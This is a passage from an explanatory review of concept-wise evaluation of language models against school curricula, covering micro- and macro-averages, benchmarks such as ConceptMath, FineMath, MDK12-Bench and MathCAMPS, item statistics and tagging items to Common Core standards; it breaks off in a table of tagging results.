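# Concept-wise evaluation of language models with school curricula

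## What a score per concept shows that an average hides

Concept-wise evaluation tests language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on individual concepts taught in school. An evaluator sorts test questions by the concept each one requires and reports a score for each concept, instead of the usual single score for the whole test. The concepts come from school curricula, which already divide subjects into teachable parts. Most of the work so far covers mathematics, and some covers school science.

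A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to many models under the same conditions to compare the results. Each question, together with its reference answer, is an item, and the aggregate score is the share of items a model answers correctly. A concept is a unit of school knowledge or skill, such as "cylinders" or "linear equations", used to categorize items. Concepts sit in a concept hierarchy, a tree like those used in curricula, with cylinders under solid shapes and solid shapes under geometry. A model's concept score is its accuracy on the items of one concept, and its concept profile is the full list of these scores.

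A model's scores can vary widely between concepts. *ConceptMath* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested LLaMA2-13B, a now long outdated open model from Meta, on English elementary-school mathematics, and it answered 44% of the items correctly. It averaged 15% on its ten weakest concepts, which included cones, spheres and cylinders, and 52% on the other 33. (Each concept had only about twenty items, so the ten lowest scores partly reflect bad luck.) Someone who saw only the 44% could reasonably have thought the model was mediocre at everything.

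### The aggregate as a weighted mean

Suppose every item belongs to exactly one of $K$ concepts. Concept $k$ holds $n_k$ items, which is its cell size, and the model answers $c_k$ of them correctly, so its concept score is $s_k = c_k / n_k$. With $N$ items in all,

$$\text{aggregate} = \frac{c_1 + \dots + c_K}{N} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{N}\, s_k .$$

This only regroups the correct answers, but it makes the weights visible. Each concept counts in proportion to the number of items collected for it, regardless of whether it matters to the people who will use the model. The same identity holds at every level of a hierarchy, so the geometry score is a weighted mean of the scores of the concepts below it. The identity fails if an item counts under two concepts, because the weights then add up to more than one.

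An invented example shows how much the weights can do. Take two models and four concepts.

| | Fractions | Equations | Angles | Cylinders | Aggregate, equal cells | Aggregate, 5 cylinder items in every 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 35% | 80% | 92% |

With equal cells the models tie, but they are not interchangeable for someone who needs the volume of a cylindrical tank. If cylinders make up 5 of every 100 items, Model B's aggregate rises to 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 35 = 92%, and it leads by 12 points even though its score on each concept is unchanged. Its failure on cylinders lowers its aggregate by only 3 points, the concept's weight (5%) times the shortfall (60 points). A reader who sees only the aggregate would struggle to tell this failure from slightly weaker performance across all concepts.

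The same thing happens in real benchmarks. *FineMath* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sorted 1,584 Chinese elementary-school word problems into 17 types. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 73% overall but 38% on counting problems. There were 60 counting problems, so solving all of them would have raised GPT-4's overall score by just over 2 points.

Even a high average can hide a weak concept. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* model card, from July 2024, reports that the largest model of that family scored 96.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 1,319 test items. That leaves about 42 wrong answers, which could be scattered across many concepts or could all belong to one concept of 60 items, on which the model would then score 30%.

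The best current evidence on how much real models with similar averages differ by subject is in *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), which pools 54 existing benchmarks, labels their items by subject and other attributes, and compares 15 open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download). Among pairs of models within 5 points of each other on the English items, the median difference in overall accuracy was 1.24 points, while the median of the average difference per subject was 4.70 points. Some of that excess is arithmetic, because differences in opposite directions cancel in an overall score but not in an average of their absolute values. The rank reversals are harder to dismiss, as 31 of the 105 pairs of models (29.5%) change order between Science and Art & Sports. The effect therefore appears in real models, although these subjects are far broader than school concepts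 and the differences are milder than those between A and B.

### Two averages

The aggregate score is also called the micro-average, because every item counts equally. The alternative is the macro-average, the plain mean of the concept scores, in which every concept counts equally regardless of cell size. In the example above, model B's macro-average is 80% in both versions of the benchmark, while its micro-average rises from 80% to 92%.

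The gap between the two has an exact form. It equals the covariance between cell size and concept score, divided by the mean cell size:

$$\text{micro} - \text{macro} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(n, s)}{\bar{n}} .$$

The average over questions and the average over concepts differ when the model tends to score higher or lower on concepts with many questions than on concepts with few. If every concept has the same number of questions, the two averages are equal, however much the scores vary between concepts.

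In FineMath, GPT-4 did best on the two largest types, scoring 89% on mixed operations (267 items) and 87% on central tendency (189 items). This helps raise its micro-average to 73.1%, compared with a macro-average of 68.8%. ConceptMath has nearly the same number of items for each concept by design, and LLaMA2-13B's micro- and macro-averages on elementary English are close, at 44.0% and about 43.4%. Its concept scores still include a zero, so similar averages don't show that a model does equally well on every concept.

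Readers of published scores have to check which average they are looking at, because the two can differ by a point or two, which is often the whole margin between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. Meta's card gives 66.7% as the macro-average of the 8-billion-parameter base model on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark described below. Meta's separate notes, *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*, give the micro-average as 65.6%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor, the largest base model has a macro-average of 61.6% and a micro-average of 59.6%. For the version of that largest model trained to follow instructions, the card labels a score of 73.3% on MMLU-Pro as a micro-average, but the notes give the micro-average as 72.2%, so the card's label is probably wrong.

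The macro-average doesn't depend on how many questions happened to be collected for each concept, but it does depend on how finely the concepts are divided. Splitting model B's cylinders into "volume of cylinders" and "surface of cylinders", at 35% each, lowers its macro-average from 80% to 71%. Merging its three strong concepts into one instead lowers it to 65%. The micro-average stays the same in both cases. It estimates how often the model will be right on questions that arrive in the benchmark's proportions, while the macro-average treats each concept on a particular list as equally important.

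A user whose questions cover a different mix of concepts can weight the per-concept scores to match, which is impossible with only an aggregate score. If half the questions concern cylinders and the rest are spread over the other three concepts, model A should get 80% right and model B 65%.

### From subject labels to curriculum concepts

Benchmarks had category labels well before any were built around a curriculum. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced MMLU in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, with 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law and at least 100 test items in each. They covered many subjects to help identify a model's "blind spots", and they found some. GPT-3, the largest model they tested, averaged 43.9%, but it scored 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, close to the 25% expected from guessing among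 four options. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems, each labelled with one of seven subjects, such as algebra or geometry, and a difficulty level from 1 to 5. Its results table lists a score for each subject beside the average.

Nearly every model announcement featured MMLU prominently, usually as a single average. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024), a leaderboard launched in May of that year, published the accuracy on each of the 57 subjects.

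Subject labels are also coarse. A label like "geometry" covers material that a teacher would spread over several years. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the MATH problems into a tree of finer skills. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 75.1% on combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on geometry that needs trigonometry.

Benchmarks moved to curriculum concepts in early 2024, with ConceptMath in February and FineMath in March. ConceptMath uses concept hierarchies that teachers laid out for elementary and middle schools in English and Chinese, with 214 concepts in all. FineMath draws on Chinese and American curriculum standards. Earlier Chinese benchmarks had grouped problems by school grade, and Liu and colleagues objected in FineMath that an accuracy of 60% for a grade does not identify which concepts a model has mastered. A grade's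 accuracy is also a weighted mean, taken over the concepts in that grade, so it can hide weak results on some of them.

*A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues, 2026) builds its items around the Next Generation Science Standards, which many American schools follow, and reports both averages. The two should hardly differ for middle school, where each of the 12 areas has 84 to 96 items. *SkillEval* (2026) extracts the skills that the questions require, instead of starting from a curriculum, and estimates each model's proficiency on every skill.

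### Who uses a profile

Developers use a profile to decide what training data to collect next. If they know that a model is weak in trigonometry, they can collect trigonometry examples instead of more data under a generic heading such as "mathematical reasoning", which Zeng and colleagues describe as the common practice. Wu and colleagues collected about 50 training examples for each of LLaMA2-13B's ten weakest concepts.

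A school, by contrast, cannot retrain the model and has to pick one, often from among those small enough to run on its own machines, so that student data never leaves the building. Schroeder and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with this situation in mind and found that size did not consistently predict performance, so picking the biggest model that fits is a poor rule. An earth science teacher would want the scores for earth science. Schroeder and colleagues are careful to call such scores observed performance, not competence, and this distinction matters more as the categories get finer.

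Some companies deploy a model for one narrow job. Wu and colleagues give the example of financial analysts, who care about calculation and statistics and much less about geometry. A low score on cones doesn't matter to them, so an average that includes cones can make a model look slightly better or worse for their work than it is. Changing the mix of test items can also change which model a company chooses. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* assembles a test set for an English legal chatbot from items that combine legal knowledge with reasoning and free-form answers. Qwen3-Next-80B came first of the 15 models on a general test set balanced across subjects, but the much smaller Qwen3-30B came first on the legal set. The margin matters here too, because a narrow test set has fewer items and a close first place could easily change on a fresh sample.

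*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* itself defends aggregate scores for tracking progress at a high level, and that seems right. One number is enough for someone who wants to know whether this year's models beat last year's at school mathematics. A score per concept is worth the extra work when a decision depends on a particular part of the subject.

Scoring each concept separately is considerably harder, mostly because each concept has few items. An evaluator first has to choose the concepts and find items for them, either by building a new benchmark from a curriculum or by sorting the items of an existing one. The evaluator then has to compute the concept scores, report how uncertain a score based on about twenty items is, and separate real weaknesses from bad luck when testing dozens of concepts at once. Pooling evidence across concepts and models can make up for some of the missing items. These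 steps should come before asking what a low score means about the model and whether training on the weak concepts improves its performance on them.

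## Building a benchmark from a school curriculum

An evaluator who builds a benchmark from a curriculum has to choose the curriculum, divide it into concepts, decide how many questions each concept gets, find the questions, and have someone check them. These choices constrain each other. Dividing the curriculum into many narrow concepts requires many questions, and questions that a language model writes in bulk need different checks from questions copied from textbooks.

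### Choosing and dividing the curriculum

Curricula differ even in elementary mathematics. For ConceptMath, Wu and colleagues had teachers draw up separate English and Chinese lists instead of translating one. The English elementary list includes coin names, sorting objects, and light and heavy things. The Chinese list has a whole branch for classic types of word problem, such as planting trees at equal distances along a road, or working out how many chickens and rabbits are in a cage from the number of heads and legs. An English profile has no score for "chickens and rabbits", so nobody can compare the two profiles concept by concept.

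Some of what schools teach is also hard to test with short written questions. *MathCAMPS* (Mishra, Poesia and colleagues, 2024) is based on the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum of 41 American states. The Common Core lists 229 standards from kindergarten to grade 8, each describing one skill, such as comparing two written numbers between 1 and 10 or solving pairs of simultaneous linear equations. *MathCAMPS* covers 44 of them, or 19%. It leaves out standards that require pupils to explain a pattern or to work with drawings, such as finding the surface area of a solid from its net. A high score on the 44 therefore leaves most of the curriculum untested, and the untested standards differ systematically from the tested ones.

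Curricula also return to the same topics year after year, so a topic doesn't naturally belong to a single grade. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark*, Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues (2026) tested what models know about Kiswahili and English as taught in the early grades. They filed each fact under the grade that first introduces it. Where their sources disagreed, they followed the official curriculum over the teacher's guide, and the teacher's guide over the pupil's book. The grade labels record only when children first meet a fact, so a grade 1 fact can still be hard for a model.

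How finely to divide the subject is mostly a matter of budget. With $K$ concepts and $n$ questions for each, the evaluator needs $N = K \times n$ questions, and good questions are expensive. A budget of 4,000 allows, for example:

| Concepts | Questions per concept | One answer moves the concept score by |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 10 points |
| 200 | 20 | 5 points |
| 80 | 50 | 2 points |
| 40 | 100 | 1 point |

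With 200 concepts, cylinders and cones can have separate scores, but with 40, both would probably be grouped under "solid shapes", where a failure on cylinders is easy to miss. The finer division leaves fewer questions per concept, which makes each score noisier. Random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so a score on 20 questions has a little over twice the random error of a score on 100.

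The hierarchy makes it less risky to divide the curriculum finely, because an evaluator can always pool the questions from related concepts. ConceptMath's English elementary hierarchy has five concepts under three-dimensional shapes, with 17 to 20 questions each, and together they give a score on 89 questions. Splitting a broad topic is harder, because someone with 100 questions labelled only "solid shapes" has to relabel them all to get a score for cylinders, and may then find that only four are about cylinders. If the labels are reliable, it seems better to start with fine concepts and use the broader topics where the fine scores are too noisy.

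Lelièvre and colleagues placed their questions on a grid of nine areas of language and seven grade levels, which makes 63 cells. They ended up with 135 questions for Kiswahili and 137 for English, or only about two per cell in each language. They use the grid only to spread the questions over the curriculum, and rightly decline to interpret the accuracy in any single cell.

### ConceptMath and FineMath

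ConceptMath almost exactly matches the budget in the table. Four elementary and middle school teachers drew up four concept systems, one for each combination of school level and language. Each system has three levels, the lowest of which contains roughly 50 of the benchmark's 214 concepts.

A team of six people with engineering degrees then collected word problems from textbooks, educational websites and search engines, aiming for about 20 per concept. GPT-4 and human experts checked every problem's solution and concept label and corrected any errors. For some concepts, the team found far fewer than 20 problems and added more by hand. Finally, GPT-4 reworded all the problems to add variety and make it harder for models to recognize them from their training data. The result was 4,011 problems.

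This procedure is sensible, but parts of it are hard to judge because Wu and colleagues don't report how many labels or solutions the checkers changed, or how often two checkers agreed. They also don't describe a second check after the rewording, although a model that rewrites 4,011 problems could easily drop a condition or change a number in a few of them. These errors would hardly affect an overall score for the whole benchmark, but in a concept with 17 questions, each one can lower the score by about 6 points.

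Concepts have 18.7 questions on average, slightly below the target of about 20. In both English systems, every concept has between 16 and 20 questions. Most Chinese elementary concepts have exactly 20, but common divisors has 11, money and prime numbers have 9 each, and temperature has 6, so a single answer moves the temperature score by 17 points. Readers of a ConceptMath profile should therefore have the number of questions per concept alongside it.

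Scores varied widely between concepts. Averaged over the 19 models that Wu and colleagues tested, about 18% of the Chinese middle-school concepts had an accuracy below 30%, while the average over all questions in that system was 43%. Averaging over models evens out chance errors by individual models, but not chance differences in the questions. All 19 models answered the same twenty or so questions per concept, so an unusually hard or faulty batch would lower all their scores. Some of the models were also poor at Chinese in general. The 18% is therefore good evidence that these questions varied greatly in difficulty for the models of early 2024, but weaker evidence about the concepts they were meant to test.

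Wu and colleagues also checked for contamination, where a model has seen test questions during training. They gave each model the first half of a question and measured how closely its continuation matched the real second half. For open models, they also looked at the 10% of words or word pieces in a question to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities were fairly high, the model had probably seen the text before. Both measures were low for all 14 models they checked. This is only mildly reassuring because GPT-4 had reworded every question, so a model could have memorized the original problem and its answer and still fail to continue the new wording. Three pairs of different models also have identical values in every column of the results, which looks like a copying error.

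FineMath, by contrast, covers only 17 types of problem but has at least 60 questions for each. Liu and colleagues collected the questions from textbooks, workbooks and the internet, discarded any that needed a picture or had no definite answer, and split questions with several parts so that each had one answer. Annotators then wrote out each solution step by step and counted the steps, treating the use of a standard formula, such as the one for the area of a circle, as one step.

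The step counts allow a rough check on whether a low score comes from the type of problem or from the length of its solutions. GPT-4 solved 83% of the one-step problems, 77% of the two-step problems and 62% of those with three or more steps. Longer solutions account for most of the gap between its 64% on equations and its 73% overall. None of the 100 equation problems can be solved in one step, and 75 need three or more, so GPT-4's general success rates predict a score of 0.25 × 77 + 0.75 × 62 = 66%. Counting problems are evenly spread over the three levels, which predicts 74%, but GPT-4 scored 38%. This suggests a problem with counting or with the counting questions. ConceptMath doesn't label the number of steps, so the same calculation would require annotating it first.

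FineMath also shows how contamination can distort a profile. Liu and colleagues marked every question that shared a run of 13 characters or words with Ape210K, a large public set of Chinese word problems that developers often use for training. MathGLM-10B, which was trained on that set, solved 71% of the marked questions and 37% of the rest, while GPT-4 solved 67% and 74% respectively. Overlap varied widely by problem type and was among the highest for basic geometry, where MathGLM-10B beat GPT-4 by 74% to 70% despite being far behind overall. A reader who saw only the profile would have concluded that the smaller model was especially good at geometry. A benchmark with concept scores should therefore report overlap for each concept, because a model can have largely memorized the questions for one concept even when the overall overlap is low.

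### Equal counts or exam frequencies

ConceptMath gives every concept about the same number of questions, unlike real exams. *MDK12-Bench* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark that keeps the proportions found in school exams. It contains 141,320 exam questions in six subjects, including mathematics and geography, and a little under half of the questions come with images. Its hierarchy has six levels: subject, grade, subfield, curriculum, topic and knowledge point. The 6,225 knowledge points at the lowest level are roughly what this field otherwise calls concepts.

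Zhou and colleagues started with 5.8 million questions from public collections of school exams and filtered them in stages. Automatic rules removed duplicates, incomplete questions and unreadable images, which left 4.2 million. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then checked whether the questions and answers were consistent and correct, which left 0.6 million. Teachers reviewed these against the curriculum and kept 0.2 million. A last round of formatting, translation from Chinese and checking produced the final set.

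That is an average of 23 questions per knowledge point, slightly more than in ConceptMath, but the questions are spread unevenly. The most common 10% of knowledge points account for about 70 to 80% of the questions. If each question counts under one point, the 620 or so most common points average about 160 to 180 questions each, and the other 5,600 average 5 to 8. Zhou and colleagues kept this imbalance on purpose, because real exams test the basics often and specialized topics only occasionally.

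The aggregate score from such a benchmark estimates how often a model would answer real exam questions correctly, which an average over ConceptMath's equal cells can't do. But most knowledge points have too few questions for a usable score, and these are the points where a model is likely to be weak. When Zhou and colleagues ranked knowledge points by the accuracy of an early Google reasoning model, the highest-ranked were mostly common, basic topics and the lowest-ranked were mostly advanced ones, such as complex geometry and biochemical processes.

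That pattern also pushes the aggregate above the macro-average. Suppose a model gets 70% on the common points, which make up three quarters of the questions, and 50% on the rare ones. Its aggregate is 65%, but its macro-average is 52%, because the rare points make up 90% of the weight.

If every concept has the same number of questions, the concept scores are about equally reliable, so an evaluator can fairly compare a model's scores on cylinders and fractions. The benchmark then doesn't show how often each concept comes up, but an evaluator who has those frequencies from another source can weight the scores by them. If question counts instead follow frequency, a rare concept may have only five questions, and weighting can't make its score more reliable. Equal counts therefore seem better for finding weak concepts.

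The topic proportions in MDK12-Bench also may not match those of real exams. The filters removed more than 97% of the original questions, and they may well have removed more from some topics than from others. For example, geometry may have lost more questions because of poor scans.

Zhou and colleagues suggest testing a model in two stages. The model first takes a small version of the benchmark, with 14,856 questions sampled evenly over the knowledge points. The evaluator then takes the points where the model did badly and draws all the questions on them from the full set. This saves a lot of computing. It should work well for common points, where the evaluator can follow up a doubtful result on two or three questions with a more reliable one on 150, but rare points have few questions to draw. The method would work better with a generator that can produce new questions for any concept on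 demand.

### Questions written by machines

Such generators exist for the part of mathematics that follows clear rules. For each of their 44 standards, Mishra and colleagues wrote a small grammar, a set of rules that produces symbolic problems, each consisting of a list of equations and a quantity to find. The rules enforce the limits of the standard. For example, one first-grade standard covers addition and subtraction within 20, so the program rejects any problem with a larger number anywhere in its solution. Ordinary software then computes the answer, and GPT-4 turns the symbols into a story, such as one about a pirate ship.

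The answer is right by construction, but the story may not match it. To catch this, GPT-4 translates the story back into symbols without seeing the original, and the program discards the problem if the two versions have different answers. Mishra and colleagues checked 245 stories by hand and found 30 that didn't match their symbols. The back-translation caught 25 of these but also threw out 7 good ones, and about 98% of the remaining stories were faithful. Their benchmark has 4,900 problems, or about 110 per standard, and they can generate as many more as they like, so cell size is no longer a constraint for these 44 standards. The method doesn't cover the other 185 standards because nobody has written grammars for them, and for many of them probably nobody could.

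Few concepts in school science fit a grammar. In September 2026, Schroeder and colleagues instead had a language model write the whole benchmark. They used the Next Generation Science Standards, which divide middle-school science into 12 areas and high-school science into 12 more. For each area, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 100 questions with reference answers, divided evenly between recall, conceptual understanding and application.

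A program removed near-duplicates and questions outside a set range of reading difficulty, and a language model checked that each question was appropriate. Sonnet wrote replacements for those that failed. There were 4,433 rejections for middle school and 1,770 for high school. Three other models then judged whether each answer was correct and whether the question fitted its standard. Schroeder and colleagues dropped every question on which the three disagreed (45 for middle school and 44 for high school) and every question that all three rejected. This left 1,078 middle-school and 1,150 high-school questions, with 84 to 99 in each of the 24 areas.

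Nine open-weight models answered every question three times. Another language model graded the answers and could give half marks on the conceptual and applied questions. A majority vote over the three attempts determined the scores by area. The three strongest models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, all scored at least 96% in each of the 24 areas. The weakest was Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, whose scores were much more uneven.

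The table gives the middle-school results, with Llama's high-school scores for comparison. The third column leaves out the questions that Schroeder and colleagues call trivial, those on which 95% or more of the models' answers were correct. (These counts come from rounded percentages and could be off by one or so.)

| Area | Questions | Not trivial | Lowest score of the three strongest models | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B, high school |
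|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matter | 87 | 38 | 98% | 72% | 73% |
| Forces and motion | 91 | 36 | 97% | 80% | 84% |
| Energy | 84 | 30 | 100% | 82% | 90% |
| Waves | 88 | 29 | 99% | 82% | 91% |
| Organisms | 89 | 19 | 98% | 85% | 83% |
| Ecosystems | 96 | 17 | 97% | 90% | 88% |
| Heredity | 85 | 23 | 100% | 89% | 77% |
| Evolution | 89 | 29 | 100% | 82% | 83% |
| Earth in the universe | 96 | 46 | 98% | 70% | 66% |
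| Earth's systems | 94 | 36 | 98% | 79% | 68% |
| Earth and human activity | 91 | 20 | 98% | 93% | 96% |
| Engineering design | 88 | 14 | 99% | 99% | 94% |

Llama's low scores on matter and on the Earth's place in the universe are probably not due to chance. They appear at both school levels, which use separate questions, and Granite 3.3 8B, an IBM model of the same size, also has its lowest scores in these two areas at both levels. The scores alone can't show whether these areas are harder for small models or Sonnet wrote harder questions for them.

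One of the three judges, gpt-oss-120b, also took the test and came first. Any question where it had disagreed with the reference answer as a judge was left out, so the test was slightly easier for it than for the other models. The effect can't be very large. If it had been the only judge to disagree on all 45 disputed middle-school questions, and had then got them all wrong in the test, keeping them would have lowered its score from 99% to about 95%. It would no longer be first, but would still be among the better models. Choosing judges that aren't being tested would easily avoid the problem.

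The three model judges can't replace human review. Schroeder and colleagues had one of the paper's authors, who had taught science for ten years and had no part in generating the questions, review 240 of them. She found no wrong answers and judged that 236 of the questions (98.3%) fitted their standard. The other four were all close to theirs. For instance, one question asked for the unit of frequency, while its standard concerns the relation between a wave's amplitude and its energy.

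She also noticed that none of the 240 questions had a diagram or graph or required the reader to interpret data, and that mathematical relationships mostly appeared in words. The science standards, however, largely describe what students should be able to do. One high-school standard requires students to create a computer simulation of how resource management affects biodiversity, but the corresponding question was about what an ecosystem service is. She rejected that question, though no short written question could have tested the standard fully. The scores in the table are therefore best read as scores on the factual and conceptual part of each area.

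Lelièvre and colleagues had a person review every question that passed their automatic steps, and this was worth the effort. For Kiswahili, a teaching expert dropped 12 of 150 questions and corrected 9, and then a native speaker dropped 3 more and edited 10. Many of her edits added correct answers that the generating model had missed. Without these edits, the benchmark would have marked those answers wrong.

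### When nearly every answer is right

The strongest models in the science test are at the ceiling, meaning that they answer nearly everything correctly, and the scores can no longer separate the models or the areas. Test designers have two standard statistics for studying this. Item difficulty is the share of test-takers who answer an item correctly, so, rather confusingly, a high difficulty means an easy item. Item discrimination measures how much better strong test-takers do on the item than weak ones. With $M$ models, and $x_{im} = 1$ if model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise, one common version is

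$$p_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} x_{im}, \qquad D_i = p_i^{\text{top}} - p_i^{\text{bottom}},$$

where "top" and "bottom" are the best and worst thirds of the models by total score. An item that the best third solves and the worst third fails has $D_i = 1$. An item that everyone solves has $D_i = 0$.

Easy items can't discriminate much. If only a share $1 - p_i$ of the models fail an item, discrimination is highest when all of them are in the bottom third, which gives $D_i = 3(1 - p_i)$. For an item with a difficulty of 0.95, the maximum is 0.15. Schroeder and colleagues' figures follow this pattern. Recall questions on forces and motion in middle school had an average difficulty of 0.97 and an average discrimination of 0.07. Applied questions on the Earth's place in the universe were harder, at 0.89, and discriminated better, at 0.24. The low discrimination therefore mostly follows from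 the models getting the questions right, and doesn't show that Sonnet wrote bad ones.

About 70% of the questions at each school level were trivial, so the areas have fewer useful questions than their totals suggest. Engineering design has 88 questions in middle school, but only about 14 of them distinguish between the models. In high school, 11 of 97 do. A difference between two models in that area therefore depends on very few questions.

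These statistics also depend on which models are tested. With nine models, much of the discrimination comes from the two weakest, and without them even more questions would count as trivial. Larger panels give more stable statistics. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) computed both statistics for 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions with 122 models and found them fairly stable when the mix of models changed.

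When models score close to 100%, errors in the benchmark start to matter more than the models' own errors. Suppose 1% of the middle-school science questions, or about 11, have a wrong or ambiguous reference answer, which is compatible with a reviewer finding none in 240. A model that scores 99% has also missed about 11 questions, so its apparent weaknesses could all be faults in the benchmark. A few faulty questions can easily fall in the same area, which could make the model look weak on a concept.

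The reviewer's time is better spent on the questions that strong models miss than on a random sample. *MMGist* (2026) examined 23,250 questions from 18 benchmarks for models that process images and found 695 that none of 12 models could solve. Human checkers confirmed that 27.8% of these were defective. Nearly three quarters had no confirmed defect, so deleting every unsolved question would throw away the most informative ones. Lelièvre and colleagues instead keep the questions that no model gets right and flag them for the human reviewer.

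They are stricter about easy questions. Before the human review, they tested ten models on all the questions and dropped those that every model answered correctly, which removed 217 of 377 English questions and 85 of 307 Kiswahili ones. They also cut others to favour questions that better distinguish between models. The ranking of the ten models did not change, so the dropped questions were not needed to compare them. The best models still score above 90% on the remaining questions. The ten models varied widely in ability, and many questions were kept because only the weaker models failed them. This kind of filtering spreads out the scores of weaker models but does little to separate the strongest.

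Removing easy questions harms concept scores in ways that a ranking of models doesn't show. In Kiswahili, the selection removed all the pre-primary questions and 80% of those on how language works in context. A profile should include concepts that every model has mastered, because that is also a result. A score on the remaining questions can also understate what a model knows. A model that scores 70% on them may know well over 90% of the curriculum, because the filter removed questions it could answer. An evaluator can keep the full set to estimate how much of each concept a model has mastered and use a harder subset to compare models.

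Harder questions on the same concept would be better still, provided that the difficulty comes from the concept. Zhou and colleagues reworded exam questions, changed their format and altered the colours and style of the pictures, and the average accuracy of six models fell by more than 11 points. Such changes are a useful test of robustness, but a wrong answer caused by inverting a diagram's colours is not evidence of a gap in the model's knowledge of physics. Questions that need longer solutions have a similar drawback, as the equation problems in FineMath illustrate. For the science standards, questions with graphs, data and formulas are more promising additions, because the teacher found them missing and the standards already cover them.

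Whatever an evaluator does, the benchmark will probably become worse at separating the leading models over time. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) studied 60 benchmarks and found that leading models' scores bunch together more on older benchmarks and less on those with larger test sets. These are correlations, and large test sets may differ from small ones in other ways. In school mathematics, models have approached the maximum score in the early grades first. In 2024, GPT-4o already scored 98% on the questions that Mishra and colleagues generated for kindergarten through grade 3, but 64% on those for grade 8. Today's best models probably also score close to the maximum on ConceptMath's English questions, since GPT-3.5 could already solve about 90% of them under the most favourable prompt.

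A school that wants a model for middle-school science can see from the table that three models of moderate size know the facts in all 12 areas, so it can choose between them on price or speed. Because these scores are at the ceiling, an evaluator looking for weak concepts needs smaller models or harder material, and for those it may take less work to start from existing questions.

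## Sorting an existing benchmark into concepts

Most benchmarks have no concept labels, or only broad ones such as "geometry". An evaluator can still get a concept profile from one by tagging every item with concepts from a published curriculum, or by having a language model read the items and propose its own categories. Both methods take much less work than writing thousands of questions. They also work on old results, because the evaluator needs only the items and a record of which ones each model answered correctly. The main risk is tagging items with the wrong concept.

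### Tagging items against a curriculum

The Common Core arranges its mathematics standards in a tree with four levels: grade, domain, cluster and standard. For example, the code 4.NBT.A.1 stands for grade 4, the domain "Number and Operations in Base Ten", its cluster A on place value, and the first standard there. To meet this standard, pupils must know that a digit in a whole number is worth ten times what it would be worth one place to the right. An evaluator can treat the standards as concepts and the clusters as broader topics.

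*MathFish* (Lucy, August and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models can place problems in this tree, which has 385 standards once high school is included. It used about 9,900 problems from two free online curricula whose publishers had labelled them with standards. Publishers might leave out standards that also fit, and a model that found those would look wrong. To check how often this happens, six teachers who review curricula professionally looked at 136 pairs of a problem and a similar standard that its publisher hadn't listed. Only 3 of the pairs matched, so the publishers' labels are a fairly good answer key.

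In the verification task, a model decides whether a problem matches a single given standard. This is hard when the standards are close. For example, a problem about finding the weight of ten marshmallows that weigh 7.2 grams each matches a grade 5 standard on place value, but not the grade 4 standard above, which covers only whole numbers. GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the three models tested, made more mistakes the closer a wrong standard was to the right one. It was also more lenient than teachers when checking problems it had written for a given standard, accepting 96% as full matches, while teachers accepted 52%.

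The tagging task is closer to what an evaluator needs. The model picks the domains that fit the problem from a list of 12, then clusters within those domains, and finally standards within those clusters. It can follow several branches or answer "none" at any level. GPT-4's standards matched the publisher's exactly for 4.8% of the problems and included at least one of them for 50.2%. GPT-4 assigned an average of 3.05 standards per problem and the publishers 1.66, so at most 54% of its tags can have been right. Since half the problems had no right tag, the real share was probably no more than about a third.

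About 80% of the tags were still in the same domain as a correct standard, though only 45% were in the same grade. The scoring was also strict in a way that matters less for evaluating models. For the teachers, a problem matches a standard if working on it helps students learn everything the standard describes, whereas an evaluator wants to know what the problem requires. For example, a grade 8 problem on linear equations requires multiplication, but a teacher wouldn't use it to teach multiplication. Some of GPT-4's extra tags were probably for skills that a problem requires but doesn't help teach.

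Lucy and colleagues then ran the same tagger on the test items of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. According to its tags, GSM8K covers 32% of all Common Core standards and 56% of those up to grade 5. The three most common tags, which went to 250, 200 and 190 items, were all for word problems with the four basic operations. The coverage figures are probably too high, because one wrong tag can make a standard look covered, and this tagger produced many wrong tags. Even so, the audit shows that a high score on GSM8K mostly reflects skill at arithmetic word problems, and that sorting its items by concept cannot produce a reliable geometry profile.

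Newer results are better, partly because the tasks are easier. Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, used 3,011 items from kindergarten to grade 5, about half of them mathematics and the rest reading. Experts had linked each item to exactly one skill. The model received the grade and subject and chose among 12 to 31 mathematics skills. In a second version, a simpler program first compared the item's wording with each skill's and kept the 15 most similar skills.

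Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, had the harder job of tagging 4,118 questions from a Chinese learning platform with New York State's 480 mathematics concepts. GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, first chose clusters and then concepts within them. The table gives the share of mathematics items that each model tagged correctly. (For the K–5 items, the percentages combine the results for the six grades.)

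| Tagger | Items | Choices | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | MathFish problems | 385 standards, several per item | 5% exact, 50% with some overlap |
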